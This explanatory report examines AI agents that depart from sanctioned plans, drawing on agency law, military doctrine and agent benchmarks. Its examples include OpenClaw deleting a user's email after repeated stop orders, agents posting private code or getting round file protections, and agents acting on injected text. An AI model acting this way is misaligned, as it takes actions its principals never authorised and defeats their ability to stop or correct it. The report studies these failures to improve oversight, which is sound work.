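# Supervising autonomous agents that depart from their approved plans

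## What counts as departing from a sanctioned plan?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal with limited step-by-step direction, using tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal usually gives the agent a plan along with the task, including some steps, a goal and some limits. The plan is sanctioned once someone with the authority to approve it has done so. It can be as long as a hospital protocol or as short as one sentence in a chat. A supervisor watches the agent and can correct, pause or stop it. The supervisor may be the principal, another person, or software.

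A departure is an action outside the sanctioned plan. Many departures are harmless, because no plan can cover everything, and a principal who had to spell out every step would gain little by delegating. A departure is unauthorised if it also falls outside the scope of authority, meaning what the principal has allowed, but it is hard to tell where that scope ends.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three roles in an agent's development and use. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around it, including its tools and standing instructions. The user starts a particular run and gives the agent a goal. One party can fill more than one role.

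### The OpenClaw inbox case

An incident from February 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Summer Yue, who directs work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was running it on a Mac mini. Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that it had sorted a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Yue then had it work on her real inbox. Willison (2026) copied her account to his weblog, along with a description of her screenshot. She had told the agent to check the inbox and propose what to archive or delete, but added, "don't action until I tell you to."

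The agent began deleting. According to the timestamps in the screenshot, Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop and do nothing at 6:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "Nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", as she later told the agent in a message that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

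Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent's window has to hold both the chat and the data it handles. When the window fills, the software condenses older material to make room, and detail is lost. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, in Tom's Hardware, compares this to a compressed JPEG image. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the order to wait, which existed only in the chat, was lost.

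The agent later seemed to contradict her. When she asked about the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This reply is poor evidence. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards will probably invent an explanation. Yue's question may also have put the instruction back into the model's context.

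Accounts also differ on the damage. Goldman says the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The cut-off date in the screenshot is consistent with a partial deletion. All of this comes from Yue's posts, and the PC Gamer writer acknowledged that the whole story might be made up. Yue seems unlikely to have invented it, since it embarrassed her in her own specialty.

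### Ability, permission and authority

Ability, permission and authority are easy to confuse. That agent was able to delete email, in the sense that the model could compose the right commands. It had technical permission to do so because Yue had connected it to an account in which those commands worked. But it had authority only to read and suggest. The harm was possible because the agent's permission exceeded its authority. If Yue had given it read-only access, the deletion commands would have failed even after her instruction was lost.

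That gap tends to be wide with agents of this kind. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life, so users grant it permissions that far exceed what any one task needs. Similarly, an employer may give a cleaner the keys to a filing room without allowing them to read the files. Permissions also don't fully limit what an agent can bring about. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that an agent that cannot take some action itself might still persuade a person to take it.

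Tests of agents have mostly measured whether the agent finished the job or did something plainly harmful. AuthorizationBench, a benchmark by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues that SmarterArticles describes, treats acting outside the user's authority as a separate kind of failure, which occurred in roughly a fifth of test runs. In one case, a user permits an agent to consult a developer forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply there under the user's name, publishing sensitive code. The account's permissions allowed posting, and the post may even have helped with the error, but the user had authorised only reading.

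### Actual authority

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, has long had to decide what counts as a departure. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of United States law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. An AI system does not fit this definition because both parties must be persons, but the legal test is still a useful yardstick.

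An agent has actual authority for an act if, when it acts, it "reasonably believes" that the principal wants the act, and bases that belief on the principal's "manifestations". Manifestations are what the principal has communicated, in words or by conduct. Actual authority also covers acts beyond the literal instruction that are "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them.

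This second part separates adaptation from overreach. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law textbook, describes someone who agrees to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy petrol on the principal's behalf even though nobody mentioned it. A mechanic told to repair the brakes doesn't need explicit permission to turn a particular socket wrench anticlockwise, but clearly doesn't have permission to open a research laboratory for new braking technology.

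An agent may also have authority to agree to some terms of a document but not others. In another of the textbook's examples, Paul sends Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam has authority to sign a purchase agreement. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, who has slipped in a clause sending Paul's claims over childhood bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign that agreement, even though Paul sent him to sign one. In 2018, a court likewise found that a tax and estate-planning attorney had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

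Whether an agent has departed from its plan is a matter of interpretation, and no list of approved commands will fully settle it. Goldman describes a consultant, Bret Greenstein, whose agent arranged a dry-cleaning pickup. It emailed the cleaner, agreed a time, and watched a doorbell camera to confirm the collection. Whether using the camera was incidental to the errand or an intrusion depends on what Greenstein had told the agent and what he had let it do before. He was pleased with the result, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the test applies at the time the agent acts. Likewise, if an instruction is vague and the agent interprets it sensibly, the act is authorised even if the principal turns out to have wanted something else.

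Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, reach a similar conclusion from the perspective of AI design. They want agents that try to do only what the principal intends, within the scope of the delegated task, and they expect an agent to infer that scope from context as a competent human listener would. They are stricter than the law in that their ideal delegate takes no action outside the scope of its task, even when the action would benefit the user. They accept the loss of useful initiative in exchange for a clear boundary. They also propose a "principle of deference", under which designers should be wary of building systems that act when their principals have explicitly told them not to. The principle applies only to prohibitions, since a system may rightly refuse an order to do something illegal or unethical. Because their definition concerns what the system is trying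 to do, a well-meaning agent can satisfy it and still misread its instructions, so it would still need a supervisor.

The Restatement's test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the principal's words, so applying it to Yue's agent does not require settling whether software has beliefs. Her order had only one sensible reading. Compaction complicates the case because, if Yue's diagnosis is right, the text in front of the model no longer contained her order, and someone who saw only that text might have thought the job was to clear the inbox. But a human assistant who mislaid a written order could hardly claim authority on that ground, and it is hard to see why a principal's limits should lapse because of how a program manages its memory.

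Her later messages raise the separate problem of whether the agent has notice of them. Under the Restatement, a principal can revoke authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Notice is rarely in doubt when the agent is a person in the room, but a message to software may sit in a queue while the current job continues.

### Forms of departure

Yue's plan was for the agent to suggest deletions, wait for her approval, and then delete. The agent deleted without waiting. Even if she would have approved every deletion, the run still broke the plan, because the pause was there so that she could decide. Skipping or reordering steps is in this sense a departure even when the final result looks right.

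The agent in the forum case departed from its plan by acting beyond scope. An agent also acts beyond scope when it does too much of what its principal asked for. SmarterArticles describes a study by Yubin Qu and colleagues whose motivating example is a coding agent that, when asked to clean up, removes every file it finds, including the only copy of a login credentials file.

Sometimes two instructions conflict and the agent follows the wrong one. In the inbox case, the same person ordered a clean-up and then ordered the agent to halt it, and the agent should have followed the later order. Choosing correctly is harder when the instructions come from different people. Tallinn and Ngo note that an AI system is always aligned with someone in particular: a developer wants it to obey the user only within the terms of service, and a government wants it to obey only within the law. Text that an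 agent comes across in an email or on a web page carries no authority, even if it is phrased as an order, but models sometimes act on it.

An agent can also fail to ask before taking a consequential step, even if its plan doesn't tell it to ask. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Most people would expect the agent to ask first, because the purchase is large and hard to undo. But if an agent asks for approval of everything, the user has to answer each request quickly and considers none of them properly.

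Finally, an agent can depart from its plan by handing work to a subagent without permission. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that left a second agent, OpenClaw, running with full system access on thousands of machines whose owners had not agreed to it. The security firm grith.ai described this as a delegation problem, in which developers had authorised Cline to act for them and the compromised Cline passed that authority to an agent they had never evaluated.

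### Control and oversight

Recognising a departure is of little use without a way to act on it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) divide the ways of acting into control and oversight, which they together call "supervision". Control operates before or during the act and is meant to prevent failure. It requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge in real time what to allow. Oversight covers review and governance through audits, incident reports, appeals and liability. It mostly finds failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones.

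Timing alone does not always settle whether a measure is oversight or control. Manheim and Homewood class a person who watches a running system as active oversight, which prevents harm only if the watcher can trigger a control. The classification also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can be seen as a production process under oversight or as a single system with a built-in control. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management but want it documented, along with the risk each measure addresses and the ways it can fail.

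Yue had both kinds of supervision. Her instruction to wait was a control set in advance, since Manheim and Homewood count limits placed in a prompt as control, and it failed when the text disappeared. She was also watching, and she noticed the deletions while they were still under way, but she had no control that worked from where she was. Her case fits one of the general ways supervision fails that Manheim and Homewood list, in which harm arrives faster than a person can understand it and react. In the review afterwards, the agent wrote her rule into a memory file that survives compaction. Oversight of one failure therefore supplied a control against the next, though that control is still text for a model to follow.

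### Four questions about any arrangement

The same questions apply to an army unit, a bank, or an agent running on a Mac mini: who set the plan, who was watching, who could stop the agent, and who answered for the result. These may be different people.

In February 2026, Yue set the plan in one sentence and was the only one watching the agent, through a chat window. The agent added the bulk deletion without anyone's approval.

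In practice, the supervisor needed physical access to the computer to stop the agent. Readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop", and PC Gamer noted that she had typed several variations but never the word on its own. If the readers were right, she could have stopped the agent remotely but didn't know how, so the command was of little use to her in an emergency.

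Yue took responsibility for it too, calling it a "rookie mistake" and saying that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. It is less clear whether she alone was responsible. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asked whether responsibility lay with the user, the developer or the lack of regulation. The researcher Kate Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies that blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. The agent's apology doesn't settle who was responsible, because apologizing has no consequences for software.

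Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Their cheesecake case shows why this is hard. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have insisted on human consent, so each can blame the others. Yue's case raised no such dispute, because Yue both gave the order and lost the email. If the messages had belonged to a client, the law on when employers are liable for their staff would have been relevant, and the makers of OpenClaw might have been involved too.

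## How often do AI agents go beyond what they were authorised to do?

Nobody has measured how often agents exceed their authority in everyday use. Researchers have instead given agents staged tasks and counted how often the agents exceeded their authority. The reported rates range from 0% to 94%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers built the tasks and worded the instructions.

Some of this work asks whether an agent followed its plan, and some asks whether it stayed within its authority.

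### Following the plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. Its standing instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigate the code to find the fault, reproduce the bug with a failing test, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests. The model reads this plan at the start and then picks each action based on what is in its context, but nothing enforces the plan.

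To score a run, software labels each action with a phase. Reading a file counts as navigation. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit to the application, and as validation after it. When two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, their labels and the software's agreed almost perfectly. The labels give three measures and an overall score:

- Phase compliance = planned phases that occur ÷ planned phases.
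- Order compliance = length of the longest sequence of phases that first occur in the planned order ÷ planned phases.
- Phase fidelity = planned phases ÷ (planned phases + kinds of unplanned phase that occur).
- Plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3), which is the geometric mean of the three.

Suppose an agent goes straight from navigation to patching and then submits its work. Two of the four planned phases occur, so phase compliance is 2/4 = 0.5. Those two occur in the right order, so order compliance is also 2/4 = 0.5. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so phase fidelity is 4/4 = 1. Plan compliance is therefore (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. In the real run with this pattern, the patch didn't fix the bug.

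Doing a phase out of order lowers the score less than skipping it, because it affects only one of the measures instead of two. In another run the agent first reproduced the bug at step 1, navigated at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. Three of the four phases are in sequence, so order compliance is 0.75, and the overall score is about 0.91 if the agent did nothing unplanned. The 0.63 for a run with no testing still seems high, so the score is better for comparing runs than for judging how much of a plan an agent carried out.

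Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories from GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the runs used 497 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a public test set. Each model worked under eight settings. One gave the standard plan and another gave no plan. Two removed a phase from the standard plan (reproduction or validation), and two added a task (running the project's existing tests or summarising the changes). Another moved patching ahead of reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

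Under the standard plan, Devstral-small completed nearly every step in order but also ran existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added anything but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which looks more like adaptation than neglect. Successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 mini's failed runs were, if anything, more compliant.

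Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates for all the models, though it raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the others. The reminders may therefore work mostly by pulling the agent back from side issues. Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. That would be a milder version of what Yue thinks happened to her inbox agent, since here the plan is still in the context.

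A bad plan could hurt performance more than having no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small defaulted to steps similar to the standard plan and fixed only slightly fewer bugs. When the plan omitted only the reproduction phase, both models reproduced bugs less consistently than they had without a plan, and their success rates fell notably. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. The results varied, though. DeepSeek-V3 performed only slightly worse when the plan omitted the validation phase, and DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands in 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, so much of its steep drop in performance had little to do with planning.

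Departing from the plan sometimes helped. Without a plan, each model fixed some bugs that it had not fixed under the standard plan, between 4 and 16 per model after the researchers allowed for chance. In these cases, the model had written a faulty reproduction test when following the standard plan, which required one, and had then kept revising its patch without success. The researchers also warn that a model may simply have remembered the fix from its training data. They recommend using compliance as a signal, for instance in a monitor that detects skipped phases, but advise against maximising it.

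Newer models have superseded all four of these, so the scores are dated. A more basic limitation for a supervisor is that the score doesn't measure whether the agent's actions were authorised. Editing a file counts as patching whether or not the principal allowed the agent to touch that file.

### Staying within authority

AuthorizationBench, the benchmark behind the forum case described earlier, directly measures whether agents stay within their authority. Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). The instruction states the principal's request in ordinary language. The completion criteria define when the task is finished. The out-of-authorisation actions are specific things the agent should not do, such as posting on the forum it was supposed only to read. The agent receives the instruction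 but not the list of forbidden actions, and nothing else it can read states these limits.

A run counts as complete if it meets at least one criterion, and as out of authorisation if it contains at least one forbidden action. A language model makes each judgement separately, so an agent can finish the job and overstep in the same run. The headline measure is:

Out-of-authorisation rate = runs containing at least one forbidden action ÷ all runs.

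The contracts come from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its principal's instruction. The researchers turned these cases into tasks and then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, which gave them 286 tasks in ten areas of work and private life. The tasks run on simulated services, where the researchers deliberately left each forbidden action technically possible, as deletion was in Yue's inbox, along with a legitimate way to finish the task.

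The study tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each ran with its reasoning effort set either low or high, in three harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context. The 24 combinations produced 6,864 trajectories, and agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of them. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in the same OpenAI harness. A human labelled 100 of the trajectories without seeing the judging model's verdicts, and the human and the model agreed on authorisation in 97 of them.

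Finishing the job was no sign of good conduct, since 19.1% of completed runs also contained a forbidden action. The other main comparisons were:

| Comparison | Out-of-authorisation rates |
|---|---|
| Low against high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful against not directly harmful (91 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Benign pressure against malicious injection (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 23.5% and 17.6% |
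| Agent consulted the principal before finishing against did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

On average, more reasoning made no difference to how often agents exceeded their authorisation, but the effect varied by model. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, and both changes were statistically significant. Extra reasoning can therefore affect how often an agent exceeds its authorisation, but it doesn't reliably reduce the rate.

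The difference between harmful and harmless actions was too small to rule out chance. Tasks with no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overstepping, which a test for damage alone would have missed.

A malicious injection is text that an attacker plants in something the agent will read, in order to steer it. Benign pressure covers ordinary circumstances, such as a vague request or a proper procedure that takes longer than a shortcut. Benign pressure led to more overstepping than malicious injection in all four models. One plausible reason is that developers have trained models to distrust planted commands, whereas a convenient shortcut doesn't look like an attack. Injection may still be at least as dangerous, because an attacker can choose the most harmful act and keep trying.

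After adjusting for model, harness, effort and area of work, Zhang and colleagues still found that the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in runs where the agent consulted its principal. This doesn't establish that making agents ask more often would reduce overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. An easily noticed boundary might lead an agent both to ask and to hold back, in which case asking needn't have caused the restraint.

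Agents asked the principal at least one question in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped. In 214 of those (68.4%), every question came after the first forbidden act, too late to prevent it. Counting those 214 runs as ones where the agent didn't consult the principal would widen the gap between the groups, but the comparison would be unfair because an agent that oversteps with its first action has no chance to ask beforehand.

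The principal was also simulated. A language model played the part from a near-fixed script, was always available, and was instructed to refuse any forbidden action the agent proposed. A real person may be asleep, or may approve a request without reading it after handling many others. To show that consultation works, a study would need to assign runs at random to agents that must consult the principal and agents that need not, preferably with real people answering.

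### Why the rates vary so much

Zhang and colleagues read too much into the benchmark figure when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Every task in the benchmark puts some pressure on the agent, and 118 of the 286 contain a malicious injection, which is surely a far higher share than in an ordinary week's work. The 44 original cases come from public English-language sources, so they reflect the failures that people noticed and thought worth publicising.

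Other features lower the figure. The researchers fixed the forbidden actions in advance, so any other unauthorised action would not be counted as a violation. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns. Departures that build up over days, or along a chain of several agents, had little chance to appear.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as overstepping. Some tasks contain a phrase with two plausible readings, only one of which the principal intended. Under the Restatement's test, an agent that reasonably chose the wrong reading would have actual authority, but the benchmark would count the act as overstepping. The benchmark can also leave out acts that a person would count. In one task, the principal asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human reviewer thought this went beyond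 the instruction, but the model acting as judge did not, because the forbidden action on its list was sending the full export of the user's records.

Rates are much higher in a test with more temptation. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a legitimate but laborious route and an attractive unauthorised shortcut. The most capable of their 13 models took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. The legitimate route was usually workable, since at least one model finished without overstepping on 86% of the tasks analysed. But Cao and colleagues automatically accepted a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, and they revised tasks that failed this check. They therefore call the benchmark a stress test and say it does not estimate how common the problem is in ordinary use.

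In their results, more capable models also seem to overstep more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks and overstepped in 57% of runs, while Llama 4 Maverick completed 27% and overstepped in 3%. Part of the difference is that an agent that barely starts a task has few chances to overstep. In AuthorizationBench, where most combinations of model and harness completed more than 90% of the tasks, completion and overstepping were unrelated.

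The wording of the prompt affects how often agents overstep as much as temptation does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) ran about 7,500 trials of coding agents on harmless tasks. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state what it was authorised to do, and in none when it did. Qu sees this as a flaw in tests that state the scope, because the agent can check its actions against the text without working out any boundary for itself. But the result is encouraging for someone who only wants the agent to behave, since a plain statement of limits is easy to write.

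In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off real coding sessions partway, then had one language model play the user and the computer while another continued as the agent. They did this because models sometimes recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it. A separate judge could not reliably tell the continuations from real sessions, but the method doesn't work on every model.

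The experiments covered three situations: the user asked only questions, so any change to the code was uninvited; the agent's own login failed while a colleague's was within reach; or the file the agent needed was protected against editing. Across these situations and three models, agents overstepped in 1% to 94% of runs. Only the use of a colleague's login was rare, at 1% to 6%. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited getting round the file protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

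Most of the overstepping Lim and Neo found was minor. On a 1-to-10 scale of how far the agent went and how much it mattered, the three models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten runs scored 1. Agents can therefore overstep often but do little harm, so a supervisor would want to know how serious the oversteps are as well as how many there are.

### What users report

Complaints and incident reports come from real use, which the staged tests lack, but they say even less about frequency. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. They used a language model to sort 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories. Several of these match the forms of departure described earlier:

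| What users reported | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from an expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Acting outside the scope of the task | 7.5% |
| Failing to ask before a consequential step | 4.2% |
| Handing work to sub-agents beyond what the user allowed | 0.6% |

These percentages are shares of complaints, so the 7.5% for scope doesn't measure how many tasks go wrong. The shares don't reliably show which failures are most common either. Mittal and colleagues also showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had met each kind of failure. How often a category appeared on Reddit had no relation to how many of these users had experienced it. Excessive flattery, for example, made up 1.3% of the complaints, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had seen it.

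The same study suggests that people are least likely to report the more serious departures. Users rated the failures they considered most severe as the hardest to notice, including getting round security controls, failing to ask, and unsanctioned delegation. The 0.6% figure for unsanctioned delegation could mean that it's rare, or that few people can see what their agents delegate to others.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented cases from incident databases into 12 kinds of failure. It identifies a "boundary violation", in which an agent went further than the user understood they had delegated, in 261 of them (38%). In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

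The figures of 38% and 7.5% don't necessarily conflict, because Wang and colleagues let one incident count under several headings and include simple systems as well as autonomous ones. One incident they class as a boundary violation involved an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Their databases also over-represent incidents that reached the news, and they caution that the counts describe the public record, not how often each failure happens.

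### Why agents depart

The simplest explanation for overstepping is that the extra step looks useful. Cao and colleagues describe an agent that has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. To improve the draft, it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox, which nobody told it to do. It is still working towards the user's goal. Collecting too much data early in a run was the most common kind of overstepping in their tests. In each task, they had planted a detail in the results of a legitimate step that made the next, unauthorised step seem natural but didn't tell the agent to take it.

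Zhang and colleagues list 14 pressures that can lead an agent to exceed its authorisation. Five come from the principal's instructions, including an old order that no longer applies, goals that can't all be met, and a standing setting that conflicts with today's request. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings. A large volume of material may cause the agent to lose track of a limit set early on. A tempting item may sit next to the one the agent is supposed to handle, or a person with no authority may suggest that the extra step would be fine. The list helps in designing tests, but the benchmark can't show how much these pressures raise the rate of unauthorised actions, because every task includes one of them.

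Training may explain why agents give in to such pressures. Moonshot AI has reported that its Kimi K3 model is excessively proactive when it meets small obstacles or unclear requests, and suspects that training on long tasks is responsible. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised in order to keep a task running. Lim and Neo, who collected these reports, distinguish such overeagerness from sabotage, in which a model pursues aims at odds with the user's. A model could learn to push past obstacles if training rewards finished tasks and rarely penalises unauthorised steps along the way. None of these studies tested this explanation by training a model differently.

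The explanations supported by experiments are more modest. Qu's comparison shows that agents overstep more when nobody has stated the limits, and the results with plan reminders suggest that agents drift from their instructions when those are far back in the context. A principal can act on both findings without knowing how the model was trained.

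## How do armies deal with subordinates who depart from orders?

Armies have always had to give instructions to people they cannot watch. They have developed rules about when a subordinate may abandon the plan, and courts have developed others about when a commander is responsible for what subordinates did.

### The chain of command

A chain of command is the designated line of people through whom authority passes. A battalion commander gives orders to company commanders, who turn them into narrower orders for their platoon leaders. Each commander passes on only part of their authority and cannot pass on more than they have. Platoon leaders report back up to the company commander on where their platoon is, what it has found and whether it can still do its task, and they refer up any decision beyond their authority.

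A commander who delegates authority for a task remains responsible for it, and the subordinate becomes responsible as well. US Army regulations hold commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. If delegating removed that responsibility, a commander could escape blame for a risky job by handing it to someone junior.

A person can answer for something without being guilty of a crime. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan while its captain was asleep in his cabin, and seven sailors died. The US Navy removed him from command, which required only that the ship was his. It also brought criminal charges against him but later dropped them. In Shavit and colleagues' cheesecake case, by contrast, nobody had settled beforehand who would answer for the agent's purchases.

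### Mission command

An order may no longer fit the situation by the time a subordinate carries it out. The US Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) describes an approach in which commanders explain the purpose of an operation and leave much of the method to subordinates. The Army traces this approach to *Auftragstaktik*, which Prussian reformers developed after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Commanders set a clear goal, a time frame and the resources, and subordinates planned the rest. Officers had to adapt to what they saw, even if that meant going against earlier instructions.

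Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end of it. Disciplined initiative means acting on one's own judgement, within that intent, when the orders no longer fit. It is disciplined because the subordinate follows the orders for as long as they do fit, and tells the commander about the change as soon as possible. The commander has authorised such departures from the plan in advance.

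Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to seize a bridge and hold it until dawn. When the lieutenant arrives, the bridge has collapsed and her radio is dead. A scout reports an undefended bridge two kilometres upstream, so she takes the whole platoon there.

If the captain's stated intent was to get the battalion across the river at dawn, she acted properly, because the collapsed bridge is useless for that and the other one will do. If the intent was to keep the enemy off the road that runs along the near bank, past the end of the collapsed bridge, she acted improperly, because the road is still open and she has left it unguarded. The order, the facts and her decision are the same in both cases, so whether she acted properly depends on the purpose of the order.

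Suppose the captain had also forbidden anyone to go upstream of the railway line between the two bridges, because friendly artillery would be firing there. The move would then be wrong under either intent. The lieutenant can see that the bridge is gone, but she doesn't know whether the artillery plan has changed. Initiative makes sense when the subordinate knows more than the commander, but commanders often set limits because of facts that only they know.

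This matters for AI agents because when they overstep, they are often still serving the stated purpose. In Cao and colleagues' tests, for example, an agent searched a manager's mailbox to improve an email. A statement of intent alone might have encouraged that search, so an agent given room to improvise also needs explicit limits. Such limits worked in Qu's trials.

The case for initiative is also weaker when asking is easy. The Army's 1905 field regulations, which the manual quotes, advised against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime. An agent tidying an inbox can usually send its principal a question in seconds, so it has less excuse than the lieutenant for guessing, at least when the principal is available to answer.

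Mission command also depends on who the subordinates are. The US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists seven principles: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Armies build the first three over years of training together, whereas Yue's trust in her agent rested on a few weeks with a test inbox. Even in armies, the results are uneven. General Townsend, who headed the Army's training command, conceded in the same article that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

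### Orders that a soldier must refuse

Besides the departures that mission command permits, the law requires soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person would recognise as illegal. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), addresses this duty indirectly by limiting the defence of superior orders. A soldier accused of a war crime can use that defence only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

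US military law has a similar rule. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He claimed his captain had ordered the killings. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973, reasoning that even the most ignorant soldier must know he may not kill unresisting captives.

A soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders is narrow. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one whose lawfulness is merely doubtful risks punishment. The duty also extends only to refusal, so a soldier who won't fire on prisoners does not gain command of the platoon. Designers of agents could keep the same distinction. An agent that declines an illegal task leaves its principal in control, but if it acts on its own to stop the principal, it takes authority that nobody gave it. Tallinn and Ngo's principle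 of deference draws a similar line.

### Command responsibility

A commander who orders a crime is guilty of it under the ordinary rules of criminal liability. Command responsibility covers a commander who did not order the crime but failed to control the people who committed it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out what the prosecution must prove.

The forces must have committed a crime within the ICC's jurisdiction, and they must have been under the commander's effective control, meaning that the commander had the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed this test in the 1990s, partly because militia leaders often held real power without formal rank. The test also protects an officer whose rank gave him no real power over the troops.

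Under Article 28, a military commander is liable only if they knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that their forces were committing crimes or about to. Lawyers call the second case constructive knowledge, and it means that commanders can't avoid liability by not asking. The test is more lenient for civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

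The commander must also have failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within his or her power to prevent the crimes, repress them (which includes punishing the culprits), or refer the matter to authorities who can investigate and prosecute. These duties arise at different times, and punishing soldiers afterwards does not excuse a commander who could have stopped them beforehand. Finally, the crimes must have resulted from the failure to exercise proper control, though ICC judges have disagreed about how close that link must be.

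Much depends on what is reasonable for a commander who is far away. Two famous cases point in opposite directions.

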